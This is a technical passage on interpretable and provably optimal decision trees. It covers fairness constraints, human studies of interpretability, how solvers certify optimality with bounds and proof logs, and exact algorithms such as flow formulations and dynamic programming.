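Suppose a lender's decision tree approves 80 of the 100 applicants in one group who would repay, and 35 of the 50 in another. The true positive rates are 80% and 70%, and the 10-point gap breaks an equal-opportunity limit of 5 points. Each rate is a count of correctly or wrongly classified training records divided by a fixed number, so the gap is a linear expression. The two inequalities in the table together limit its absolute value. They apply only to the training records, so new applicants may show a larger gap.

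A fairness limit on outcomes can also conflict with applying the same rule to everyone. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that, under several of these limits, the most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each group. A lender might approve people in one group at a 60% predicted chance of repayment and people in another at 55%. The rule would be provably optimal and readable, but an applicant turned down at 58% could see from it that she would have been approved in the other group, and she could reasonably object.

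Jo and colleagues tested their method, FairOCT, on three standard data sets: 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, incomes from the 1994 US census, and 1,000 German credit records. The protected features were race, sex and age. They trained trees of depth one to three under a range of gap limits, allowed three hours for each, and measured accuracy on a held-out quarter of the records.

On the COMPAS data, accuracy ranged from 55% to 68% and the gap between racial groups from zero to 25 points. Near-complete parity therefore reduced accuracy by up to about 13 points. On the census data, accuracy varied by at most 5 points. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless and Dash, 2021) likewise reports a "modest trade-off in accuracy" from imposing equal opportunity or equalized odds on rule sets.

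Jo and colleagues also compared their trees with less readable models, such as random forests and neural networks, trained for fairness with other methods. At the same gap, the best complex model was 4.2 points more accurate on average. That difference is the accuracy lost by requiring a small tree, rather than by requiring fairness. The average excludes the smallest gaps because none of the rival methods consistently achieved a gap below 5 points.

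Many of the depth-three trees were not proved optimal within three hours, and the researchers had to train on only 2,700 of the roughly 30,000 census records.

### The price of a constraint

If a solver proves the optimum both with and without a constraint, the difference between the two objective values shows how much the constraint worsens the objective. The constraint can't improve the optimum, because it only removes candidates. The table gives some of these differences for the eight records, with λ = 0.05.

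| Added constraint | Best permitted tree | Objective | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Split on a, then b | 0.20 | n/a |
| c forbidden | Split on a, then b | 0.20 | 0 |
| b forbidden | Split on c | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| a and b never on the same branch | Split on c | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| a never lowers the prediction | Split on c, then a, then b | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| Positive predictions for b = 0 and b = 1 within 20 points | Split on a, then b | 0.20 | 0 |
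| b forbidden, and positive predictions within 20 points | Same prediction for everybody | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The best tree does not use c, so forbidding c leaves it unchanged. Forbidding b makes the best available tree much worse because a is useless without b. For the same reason, keeping a and b off the same branch does as much harm as forbidding b altogether.

If a is one of two drugs that cancel each other out, taking it can reduce the chance of recovery. The monotonicity constraint doesn't allow for this, but it sounds harmless because few doctors would expect a treatment to have that effect. The best tree that satisfies the constraint predicts recovery for patients who have a positive blood test and took at least one drug. It makes only one error, but it omits the interaction that a doctor most needs to know about.

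Two constraints together can worsen the optimal objective value by more than the sum of their separate effects, so a developer who tested each one separately would miss the combined effect. The fairness limit alone leaves the value unchanged and the ban on b alone worsens it by 0.15, but together they worsen it by 0.35 and produce a tree that gives everybody the same prediction.

Without proofs of optimality, the comparison can be wrong in either direction. On the eight records, CART's tree has an objective of 0.30. With c forbidden, no first split reduces impurity. If CART stops there, its objective rises to 0.55. If it splits on a anyway, it finds the best tree and its objective falls to 0.20. Forbidding c therefore appears to raise the objective by 0.25 or lower it by 0.10, but both differences come from the quality of CART's search, because the best achievable objective is the same with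 or without c.

A solver that stops early can still give a range for how much a constraint raises the optimum. Suppose it has proved that the optimum is 0.35 with b forbidden, but without that constraint it has found only a tree at 0.30 and a lower bound of 0.18. Forbidding b then raises the optimum by between 0.05 and 0.17. Such ranges are likely to be common for fairness limits. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) reports that mixed-integer models of fair trees do not scale well beyond small data sets and shallow trees, and that one faster alternative does not guarantee optimality.

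Proof of how much a constraint worsens the best achievable objective is useful in an argument. If a bank claims that it cannot do without postcodes, a regulator can ask for the proven optima with and without them and compare the two. The comparison covers only what is in the objective, so it doesn't measure what applicants gain when the bank stops using their postcodes.

### Experiments with people

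Researchers have to watch people use a model to learn whether a constraint made it easier to understand, because the constraint's effect on performance doesn't show this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants could see its weights, while others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments the two models made the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

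In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which is what a size limit is supposed to achieve. But they followed the model no more closely than people who were given an eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

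The researchers then tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom and does not account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three. Participants who had a model tended to overestimate the price of such an apartment. Those who could see the weights did worse, because they stayed closer to the model's inflated figure. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

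The weights probably distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm reappeared, but it mostly disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. A later analysis of the first two experiments found that people who saw eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

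Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that transparency is useless. They found the flaw by reading the weights, and used it to design the three-bathroom apartment. But they could examine the model at leisure, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. The same readable model may therefore help an auditor who has time to study it but not a busy loan officer. The participants were also laypeople recruited online, working with one linear model, so doctors using a decision tree in their own specialty might behave differently.

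Studies of how model size affects interpretability disagree. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews them and cites a 2016 experiment that found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and their interpretability. It also cites a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, which had 100 students evaluate trees and rule sets and found that larger models were more interpretable. The studies disagree partly because they asked about different things. People may find a short rule easy to follow but unconvincing. For example, a doctor can instantly understand a rule that diagnoses pneumonia from a cough alone, but she would be right to reject it.

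*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which 73 people made 1,664 evaluations. Complexity was significantly linked to which options they found more interpretable. However, they judged solutions to optimisation problems rather than predictive models, and preferring an option does not prove that they understood it.

The form of a model can matter as much as its size. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's decisions from six attributes. Some participants had a decision tree that approximated the network, some had a set of linear weights, and some had both. The weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes have fairly linear effects, while the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects are not linear. This fits the eight records, where a four-leaf tree captures a pattern that no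 set of weights can.

People were also much better at using the tree when they could see it than when they had to remember it. This matters for a nurse who is expected to apply a rule from memory. They did worse when asked which attribute to change to get a different decision, which is what a rejected applicant most wants to know. Since the trees and weights only approximated the network, some errors may have come from the approximation rather than the reader.

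Whether a model is readable also depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted what a computer-controlled agent would do. Overall, they did better with a decision tree than with a description in words, but those with little experience of computer science did better with words. *EUCA* (2021) records similarly mixed reactions from lay users to a tree with two features and two layers. That is about as small as a useful tree can be, so a tighter leaf limit would not have helped any of them. Some called trees the most logical form of explanation. Others thought this one unnecessary, and one said it was "more like a program in process". Another participant only wanted to see their own position on the tree.

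### Are leaf and feature counts good proxies?

These experiments support an older objection, that researchers limit leaves and features because a solver can count them, and then call the result interpretable. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), for example, assumes that more compact models are more interpretable. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) lists the usual choices, such as the number of splits in a tree or the depth of a rule list, and doubts that practitioners always find the resulting models easier to interpret. Even Vidal and Ferry, who favour the approach, call simplicity a "practical proxy" for transparency.

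Counts are especially unreliable for comparing different kinds of model. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) measures size in coefficients for a linear model, leaves for a tree and rules for a rule set, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Jo and colleagues tried to find a common measure by counting the parameters a model needs to make a prediction. On the COMPAS data, an ordinary CART tree scored 779 and a neural network 700, so the network was simpler by this measure. They still rated the tree as easier for a person to work through, which is surely correct because a reader has to follow only one branch.

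Defenders of size limits can reply that size matters at the extremes. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a loan-default model that multiplies together powers of 42 features. The whole formula is visible, but hardly anyone could use it to explain a rejection. They cut it down to a rule with seven features that records only whether each one raises or lowers the risk. In their assessment with finance professionals and AI researchers, the simplified models seemed more readable, although the two groups preferred different versions. A feature limit would have ruled out the 42-feature formula, but it would not have settled whether the model should have five features or nine.

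The usual argument for a particular limit comes from psychology. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. This is a good reason to keep a memorised checklist short, but a weaker reason to limit a printed scoring sheet, because the user can add up the points one line at a time.

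Another reply is to count what a particular reader has to deal with. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that people subject to a decision do not care about variables that played no part in it. Their measure, the Sparse Explanation Value, is the smallest number of a person's values that must be replaced with those of a reference case, such as a typical approved applicant, to change the decision. If a rejected applicant would have been approved with a typical level of debt, the value is 1, even if the model has 20 features. Rudin also co-developed SLIM, which limits the size of the whole model. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* finds that these values are already low for most common types of model. That weakens the case for size limits as a way to help applicants, but an auditor looking for a bad rule still has to read all 20 features.

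*Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* goes further by letting users define interpretability themselves, then measures how much accuracy a model loses under their definition. This answers the objection in principle, because a solver can work with many measures besides the number of leaves. But someone still has to find out what each group of users understands, which would probably take separate experiments for nurses, loan officers and defendants, whereas counting leaves takes none.

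### Small trees with unreadable features

Limiting the number of features helps make a model readable only if people can understand the features themselves. Suppose a decision tree has three leaves, and its first split tests whether "component 17", a weighted mixture of 200 laboratory measurements, exceeds 0.42. The tree satisfies any reasonable size limit, and a patient can trace her path through it in seconds, but she still doesn't know why it classified her as high risk.

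Developers can get round a feature limit in the same way, by combining twenty features into one before training starts. The solver counts a single feature and correctly certifies the result. One defence is to restrict how features may be combined. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* allows at most two features per branching point, on the grounds that people cannot easily visualise splits on more. This works only if the original columns are readable, as age and income are. A tree that splits on the brightness of pixel 4,081 in an X-ray would be no easier to understand than one that splits on component 17.

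Naming a model's components helps if the names are accurate. Concept bottleneck models use a neural network to estimate named concepts in an image, such as "has a red wing", and then classify the image from those concepts. In an example from *Clarity* (2026), one method selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct, and another selected 54, of which 11 were correct. The shorter list is better, but half of its concepts would still mislead a reader.

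A hospital could instead ask its nurses to strike out every feature they cannot explain, and forbid the solver to use those features. This is among the simplest constraints to impose. If the solver can prove optimality both with and without the constraint, the difference between the two objective values is exactly how much the unexplained features were improving the objective.

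## What a proof of optimality proves

A regulator who compares a bank's best models with and without postcodes relies on the third premise, that a solver can prove no permitted model has a better objective. For the eight records, scoring all 244 trees would prove this, but a proof for realistic data has to rule out models without scoring them.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

Any known model gives an upper bound on the minimum, because the best model scores at least as well. The lower bound is harder to get. A solver usually derives it from a relaxation, an easier problem that drops some of the constraints and so has a minimum no higher than the original's. If the two bounds are equal, the model that gave the upper bound is optimal.

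The most common relaxation lets whole-number variables take fractional values. If the objective and the remaining constraints only add up multiples of the variables, the relaxed problem is a linear program, and its lower bound has a short proof. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, give an example with two variables. The task is to minimise 2x + y subject to

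C1: 5x − y ≥ 2

C2: 3x − 2y ≤ 1

The point x = 3/7, y = 1/7 satisfies both constraints and has an objective value of 1. Multiplying C2 by −1 gives −3x + 2y ≥ −1, and adding this to C1 gives 2x + y ≥ 1, so no point that satisfies both constraints has a lower objective value.

Both constraints have a multiplier of 1 here. Another problem might need three times one constraint plus half of another. In either case, if the left-hand side of the weighted sum equals the objective, the number on the right-hand side is a lower bound. Finding the multipliers that give the highest bound is a second linear program, the dual of the first. Duality theory guarantees that this bound equals the minimum, if a minimum exists. A list of multipliers is therefore a complete certificate of optimality for a linear program, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

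### Branch and bound, step by step

If x and y must be whole numbers, the bound of 1 still holds, but the best permitted point is x = 1, y = 1, with a value of 3. Branch and bound closes the gap between 1 and 3 as follows.

1. Solve the relaxation. The minimum is 1, at x = 3/7, which is not a whole number.
2. Split the problem. A whole number x is either at most 0 or at least 1, so the split removes the fractional point and keeps every permitted one.
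3. Examine the part with x ≤ 0. Twice C1 plus the reversed C2 gives 7x ≥ 3, which is impossible here, so the solver discards this part.
4. Examine the part with x ≥ 1. Half of the reversed C2 plus 3.5 times x ≥ 1 gives 2x + y ≥ 3.
5. Compare the bounds. The point x = 1, y = 1 has a value of exactly 3, so the gap is zero and the search stops.

In a larger problem, the parts often have fractional minima too, so the solver keeps splitting them. At any point, the lowest bound among the remaining parts limits how much improvement is still possible.

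The upper bound can come from a heuristic that doesn't prove optimality. CART's tree for the eight records scores 0.30, and an exact solver could start from it and discard every group of trees with a lower bound of 0.30 or more. Vidal and Ferry point out that a lower bound can also help to judge a heuristic. For example, a lower bound of 0.18 would show that CART's tree is at most 0.12 above the best possible objective, even if the search never finished.

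### A proof for the eight records

At λ = 0.05, each leaf adds 0.05 to the objective and each error adds 0.125. The tree that splits on a and then on b has four leaves and no errors, so it scores 0.20. We can prove that this is the minimum by sorting all the trees by their number of leaves and errors.

| Group of trees | Lowest possible objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0.55 | Half the records have each outcome, so any single prediction gets four wrong |
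| Two leaves, at least one error | 0.225 | 0.10 for the leaves and 0.125 for the error |
| Three leaves, at least one error | 0.275 | 0.15 for the leaves and 0.125 for the error |
| Two or three leaves, no errors | No such tree | No feature has a pure side |
| Four leaves | 0.20 | The leaves alone cost this much |
| Five or more leaves | 0.25 | The leaves alone cost this much |

The fourth row needs some explanation. A tree with two or three leaves has at least one leaf directly below its first split. If the tree makes no errors, every patient in that leaf must have the same outcome. But whether the first split is on a, b or c, each side includes some patients who recovered and some who did not, so the tree must make at least one error.

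This argument covers all 244 trees but involves scoring only two of them. It would still work if the table had fifty more yes/no features, provided that none of them had a pure side, even though the number of trees would then be enormous.

Suppose a solver ran out of time before it reached the fourth row. It would not have ruled out an error-free tree with two leaves, which would score 0.10, so it would return the four-leaf tree with a gap of 0.10. The tree would be optimal, but the user could not know that.

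### What a solver's answer rests on

Anyone can check the upper bound by running the finished model on the training records and counting its errors and leaves. The lower bound can't be checked this way, because there is no object that would show that no better model exists. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes this imbalance in research on small circuits. Since 2001, researchers have cut the best known circuit for one step of the AES encryption standard from 108 gates to 88. Nobody has published a lower bound for it, and simple counting gives a minimum of only 32, so the record could be close to optimal or far from it.

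For learned models, a solver does report a lower bound, but the report can be wrong or misleading. One cause is rounding. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a leading open-source solver, reports that virtually all mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small numerical errors. SLIM's error constraint shows how these errors can matter. Suppose that M is 100,000, γ is 0.1 and the solver accepts 0.000001 as zero. A patient who recovered but whose points total 0 gets a wrong prediction, so the error variable should be 1. But the solver can set it to 0.000001, because 100,000 × 0.000001 is 0.1, which is enough to satisfy the constraint. The solver then counts no error. With M at 100, the error variable would have to be at least 0.001, which the solver would not accept as zero.

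Solvers may also stop at a gap slightly above zero. Hojny and colleagues counted a nonlinear problem as solved in their tests once the relative gap reached 0.01%. For a tree with an objective of 0.20, that is 0.00002, or one record in 50,000. On a million records, a tree that passed this test could make up to 20 more errors than the best tree of the same size. Few users would care, but they should know that "optimal" can mean "optimal within a tolerance".

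Stopping the search at a time limit can leave a much larger gap. The model looks the same whether or not the search finished, so readers can't tell which happened if the developer publishes it without the gap.

Finally, solvers contain bugs. Cheung and colleagues estimate that a modern solver easily has several hundred thousand lines of code, and exact arithmetic does not protect it from programming errors. They describe wrong answers as rare. The usual safeguard is to compare the results of several solvers, which helps only if they do not share a weakness. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* that a commercial solver was the most effective option for their optimisation problems, but that its numerical instability could make the final answer wrong.

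Rounded multipliers can still give a valid lower bound, however. In the two-variable example, suppose a solver returns 0.999 instead of 1 as the multiplier for C1. The weighted sum is then 1.995x + 1.001y ≥ 0.998, whose left side differs slightly from the objective, 2x + y. If x and y are known to lie between 0 and 10, the objective is at most 0.01 below that left side, so 0.988 is a rigorous lower bound. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) repairs numerical bounds in this way, using a penalty to account for every rounding error.

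A slightly weaker bound is often enough for a learning problem. Every tree's objective on the eight records is a multiple of 0.025, so any lower bound above 0.175 proves that 0.20 is the minimum.

### Proofs that someone else can check

A proof log removes the need to trust the solver. The solver records each step of its reasoning, and a separate, much simpler program checks them. Cheung and colleagues designed a log format called VIPR, which flattens the branches of a search into a single list. The proof for the whole-number version of their example takes five lines in that style.

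| Line | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | x ≤ 0 | Assumption | A1 |
| C3 | 0 ≥ 3 (a contradiction) | 2 × C1 − C2 − 7 × A1 | A1 |
| A2 | x ≥ 1 | Assumption | A2 |
| C4 | 2x + y ≥ 3 | −½ × C2 + 3.5 × A2 | A2 |
| C5 | 2x + y ≥ 3 | Either A1 or A2 must hold | Nothing |

To verify such a list, a checker only has to add up constraints, round bounds on whole-number expressions and merge two cases that cover every possibility. The check does not depend on why the solver split on x.

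Logging and checking added moderate overhead in the first tests. On 39 fairly easy problems, an exact version of SCIP took an average of 23 seconds without logging and 48 seconds with it. Part of the difference came from a slower way of computing bounds. Checking a log took about 12 seconds, and the average log was 34 megabytes after a program had removed unnecessary lines.

Harder problems can need far longer proofs. *CASP* (2026) proves that if every instance of a hard optimisation problem had a certificate that could be checked quickly, two complexity classes would be equal, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

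SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, gives ordinary users an exact mode that can write VIPR logs. Hojny and colleagues tested it on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark with a two-hour limit and three runs per problem. The exact mode was roughly ten times slower than the standard mode and finished 161 runs, compared with 342. The log leaves out presolving, the simplification of a problem before the search begins, so the proof of the lower bound applies to the simplified problem. For some problems with only 0-or-1 variables, a separate certificate can cover presolving.

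VeriPB is a proof system for problems in which all variables are 0 or 1. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains how it proves optimality. Once a solver has found a solution, it adds a constraint to the proof log that requires a better one. If the constraints then lead to the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, no better solution exists. For the eight records, multiplying the objective by 40 gives 5 × errors + 2 × leaves, and the four-leaf tree scores 8. The solver would add the constraint that this total be at most 7, then derive a contradiction using the same facts as the table of trees above.

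Koops, Le Berre and colleagues note that in earlier applications, writing such logs could slow a solver more than tenfold, and checking them could take about 1,000 times as long as solving. They present faster logging and checking, which they consider practical, for two solvers of 0-or-1 problems. Pandey, who used a related format for circuits, found that checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. Of 121 claims that a circuit was the smallest possible, 111 passed an independent check of this kind and the other 10 followed from simple counting. This is reassuring about solvers, but the problems were small and the work is a single-author preprint.

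No learner of trees, rule lists or scoring systems appears to supply a proof log with its models, although the components needed to produce one exist. SLIM's objective and constraints are linear, so SCIP's exact mode could in principle solve a small SLIM problem and log the proof. RiskSLIM would be harder because its logistic loss is nonlinear and the exact mode handles only linear problems. Avellaneda, in *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT*, learns trees with a family of solvers for which VeriPB logging is available. Demirović, McCreesh and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning About States and Transitions to Certify Dynamic Programming*, produce proof logs for dynamic programming, which several tree learners use, but for problems such as packing and scheduling rather than tree learning.

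For now, a "provably optimal" tree is usually one for which a program finished its search and reported a gap of zero. An auditor can repeat the search with another program but can't check the original reasoning. This is probably a small risk compared with an unfinished search or a badly chosen objective. It matters most when someone relies on the proof to rule out alternatives, as a bank would if it argued that no model without postcodes could match its current one.

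### What lies outside the proof

Even a perfect log proves optimality only for the problem in the file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming mistake can make that problem differ from the intended one. In a learning problem, the file contains the training records as constraints. If a script swapped two columns while writing the file, the checker would still accept a correct proof, even though the proof would be about the wrong table.

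The proof also assumes that the records are correct. Suppose a clerk mistyped the outcome of the patient with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0 as a recovery. At λ = 0.05, the optimal tree would then have five leaves and an objective of 0.25. The fifth leaf would exist only to reproduce the typing mistake, and the solver would correctly prove that removing it would make the objective worse.

The choice of objective, including the size of the leaf penalty, is outside the proof as well.

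An optimal objective on the training records also does not guarantee good predictions for new patients. No record has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so the data do not determine what to predict for such a patient. There can also be more than one optimal tree. Here, another four-leaf tree, which replaces one of the splits on b with a split on c, also scores 0.20 but gives this patient the opposite prediction.

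### Explaining an optimal result

People can follow the proof for the eight records, but they cannot read most machine-generated proofs. Pandey's largest log was 301 megabytes, and the checker took more than seven minutes to process it. A computer can confirm every step of such a proof without giving anyone a reason for the result that they could explain to a colleague.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) warn in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* that optimality "can give a false sense of explainability". Different objectives, constraints or estimates can lead to different optimal solutions for the same real problem, and most exact algorithms offer little explanation to people without technical training. In their example, a planner uses an optimisation model to decide which districts get a health-care facility, and residents of a district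 that didn't get one ask why. Telling them the plan is optimal doesn't answer their question. A counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have opened a facility there if the district's population had been 10% higher.

Such an explanation is the smallest change to the problem's numbers that gives it an optimal solution with the desired property. A learned model can also be explained this way. If someone asks why the tree for the eight records doesn't split on c alone, the answer is that the leaf penalty would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.125. At that penalty, the two-leaf and four-leaf trees tie with an objective of 0.50. This change is a "weak" counterfactual because the desired tree only has to be one of the optimal solutions.

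Counterfactuals are generally much harder to find than the original solution, because a method has to establish the new optimum for each possible change, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Goerigk and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. They train a decision tree on random changes to the numbers to learn which changes produce the desired kind of solution, then search the tree for a small change. In tests on packing and facility-location problems, they found good explanations much faster than the available alternatives. However, the heuristic does not guarantee the smallest change, so residents might hear that their district needs 10% more people when 8% would be enough.

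Another approach is to replace the optimisation with a rule that people can apply themselves. In *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026) imagine a factory that divides its budget between machine maintenance and new products. The rule might set maintenance's share of the budget at 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of production that breakdowns disrupt. If breakdowns disrupt half of production, maintenance gets 50% of the budget. A solver still picks the individual projects within each category, but managers can see and dispute how the budget is split.

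Such a rule usually loses some of the optimal plan's value. In tests on artificial data with 16 items in four categories, rules with more nonzero weights came closer to the optimum on the training cases. With 24 nonzero weights, the exact method for choosing them was nearly optimal on those cases but showed clear signs of overfitting, that is, fitting quirks of the training cases that did not carry over to new ones. The exact method also usually reached its one-hour limit, while a lasso-based heuristic took a fraction of a second. It still usually performed better than the heuristic, and sparse linear rules could outperform small decision trees. The tests measured only the value of the resulting plans, not whether managers would find a linear rule easier to understand than a tree.

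## How optimal trees and rule sets are found

An exact method has to find a good tree and prove that no other tree is better, within minutes or hours, even when the data have hundreds of features. Greedy methods skip most of that work and can therefore miss the best tree, as the eight records show.

### Where greedy growth goes wrong

CART splits the eight records on c first because no other feature makes the groups purer. Suppose the depth limit is two, so that no patient answers more than two questions. CART then splits both sides on a, which leaves one uniform pair of records and one mixed pair on each side. The tree has four leaves and makes two errors, as many as the tree that splits on c alone makes. A tree that splits on a and then on b also has four leaves but makes no errors.

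Pruning does not help, because it removes splits from the bottom of the tree and the mistake is at the top. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern without c to show that looking two steps ahead is enough to find the perfect tree. Real data usually have many irrelevant columns, and some will match the outcome slightly by chance, so a greedy method can often find a column like c for its first split.

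### What the 1976 theorem rules out

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. Hyafil and Rivest proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the optimal tree for every data set in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This worst-case result does not rule out fast methods when the tree is shallow.

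Each path through a tree picks out a group of records, such as the patients with a = 0 and b = 1, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the tree's depth. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, give a formula for the largest number of such groups. With 100 yes/no features, it comes to 20,001 groups at depth two, 1.3 million at depth three, 64 million at depth four and 2.5 billion at depth five. For any fixed depth, the count is polynomial in the number of features.

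### Trees as integer programs

Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published the optimal classification trees (OCT) formulation in 2017. It starts from a complete tree of fixed depth, which a mixed-integer solver fills in. At each branching point, 0-or-1 variables determine whether the tree splits there and on which feature, and another variable sets the threshold. Each leaf has variables for its prediction. Each record has a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf, equal to 1 if the record ends up there. The constraints put every record in exactly one leaf and require it to satisfy the split conditions on the path to that leaf. The solver minimises the errors plus a penalty for each split.

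With 1,000 records and 16 leaves, this takes 16,000 variables just to place the records. Each test is an inequality that switches off when the record is not in the leaf, much like SLIM's error constraint. In the relaxation, a record can be half in one leaf and half in another, so the tests are half switched off and exclude very little. The lower bound then starts low and rises slowly. *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models*, a 2021 survey by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, reports that OCT could handle a few thousand records but proved optimality only for the smallest data sets or small depth limits.

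Sina Aghaei and colleagues removed those switches in the flow formulation of *Learning Optimal Classification Trees* and *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*. This is the formulation in which each correctly classified record sends one unit of flow through the tree and the solver maximises the total. The variables are the feature at each position, the prediction at each position and the flow of each record along each branch. In words, the constraints are:

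- Every position splits on exactly one feature, makes a prediction, or lies below a position that has already made one.
- The flow into a position equals the flow out of it.
- A record's flow can go left only if its value for the chosen feature is 0, and right only if the value is 1.
- Flow can exit only at a position that predicts the record's own outcome.

The objective also includes a penalty for each split. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* proves that the relaxation is tighter than those of earlier formulations.

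The problem can also be divided into parts and solved with a technique called Benders decomposition. In the master problem, the solver chooses only the splits and predictions. A simple calculation then checks whether each record's flow gets through. If a blocked record has been counted as correct, the solver adds a constraint that rules this out unless at least one of the choices blocking the record changes.

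Suppose the master problem proposes a split on c that predicts 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The patient with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 recovered, so the flow gets stuck on the left. For trees with one split, the new constraint lets the solver count this patient as correct only if the tree predicts recovery for everybody, predicts recovery on the left, or splits on b, which would send the patient right. The constraint holds for every possible tree, so the solver can keep it for the rest of the search. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees* reports that the approach was 50 times faster than the best earlier integer programs.

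Later work shrinks the problem further. *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) gives each record a weight in the flow formulation, so identical records can share one set of variables, which reduces the eight records to six. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) has no variables for individual records and describes the whole task as a linear program, which needs no whole-number variables. However, the size of this program must still grow steeply with the tree's depth unless P = NP.

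### Solving each group of records once

Dynamic programming uses a different property of trees. Once the first split is fixed, the best subtree on the left does not depend on the best subtree on the right. For a group of records R and a remaining depth d, the lowest possible cost is therefore

V(R, d) = the smaller of:
- the cost of making R a single leaf
- the lowest value, over all features f, of V(records in R with f = 0, d − 1) + V(records in R with f = 1, d − 1)

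Different trees share many of the same groups of patients. A solver reaches the patients with a = 0 and b = 1 whether it splits on a or b first, and it needs to find the best subtree for that group only once for each remaining depth. Three yes/no features give 244 trees but only 27 groups, because a path can require each feature to be 0, require it to be 1 or ignore it. Five features give 284 billion trees and 243 groups.

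As Ignatiev and colleagues recount, Siegfried Nijssen and Élisa Fromont applied this idea to trees in 2007 with the DL8 algorithm. Its successor, DL8.5, added branch and bound in 2020. The simplified version below uses the leaf penalty λ and N training records.

```
solve(R, d):
    leaf = (errors of the best single prediction for R) / N + λ
    if d = 0 or leaf ≤ 2λ: return leaf
    if (R, d) is in the cache: return the stored value
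    best = leaf
    for each feature f that divides R into R0 and R1:
        if low(R0) + low(R1) ≥ best: skip f
        left = solve(R0, d − 1)
        if left + low(R1) ≥ best: skip f
        best = min(best, left + solve(R1, d − 1))
    store best for (R, d) in the cache
    return best
```

Here low(R) is any number that cannot exceed the true cost of R. Three arguments supply most of these bounds.

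The simplest bound comes from the leaf penalty. A group either stays a single leaf or needs at least two leaves, so its objective value is at least the smaller of its value as a single leaf and 2λ. A second bound comes from records with identical features but different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so some errors are unavoidable. The third, the similarity bound, compares a new group with one that the solver has already finished. Suppose the best subtree for 200 patients makes 30 errors, and a new group contains all but 5 of those patients, perhaps with some others. The best subtree of the same depth for the new group must make at least 25 errors. If it made fewer, it would make fewer than 30 on the original group, because the 5 missing patients can add at most 5 errors.

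On the eight records with λ = 0.05, a single leaf has an objective value of 0.55. Suppose the solver first tries splitting on a. Splitting each side on b then gives two uniform leaves, which add 0.10, the minimum for two leaves, so the whole tree has a value of 0.20. The solver next considers b and c for the first split. Either would leave both outcomes on each side, so each side must add at least 0.10 and the total cannot be below 0.20. The solver therefore skips both features without searching further.

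Several solvers build on this scheme. GOSDT penalises each leaf, as the pseudocode does, while DL8.5 limits depth. MurTree limits both depth and the number of splits. For trees of depth two, it uses a special routine that counts how often each pair of features occurs together with each outcome, and gets the remaining counts by subtraction. If a record has 10 of 500 features, the routine updates 45 pairs instead of nearly 125,000. Ignatiev and colleagues report that this and other improvements made MurTree orders of magnitude faster than DL8.5.

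STreeD extends the recursion to other objectives, such as weighting some errors more heavily than others, and to some fairness limits. It requires the task to be separable, which means that the best choice of subtree does not depend on the rest of the tree. Integer programming does not require this, so it may be easier to use for an unusual constraint, although it is usually slower.

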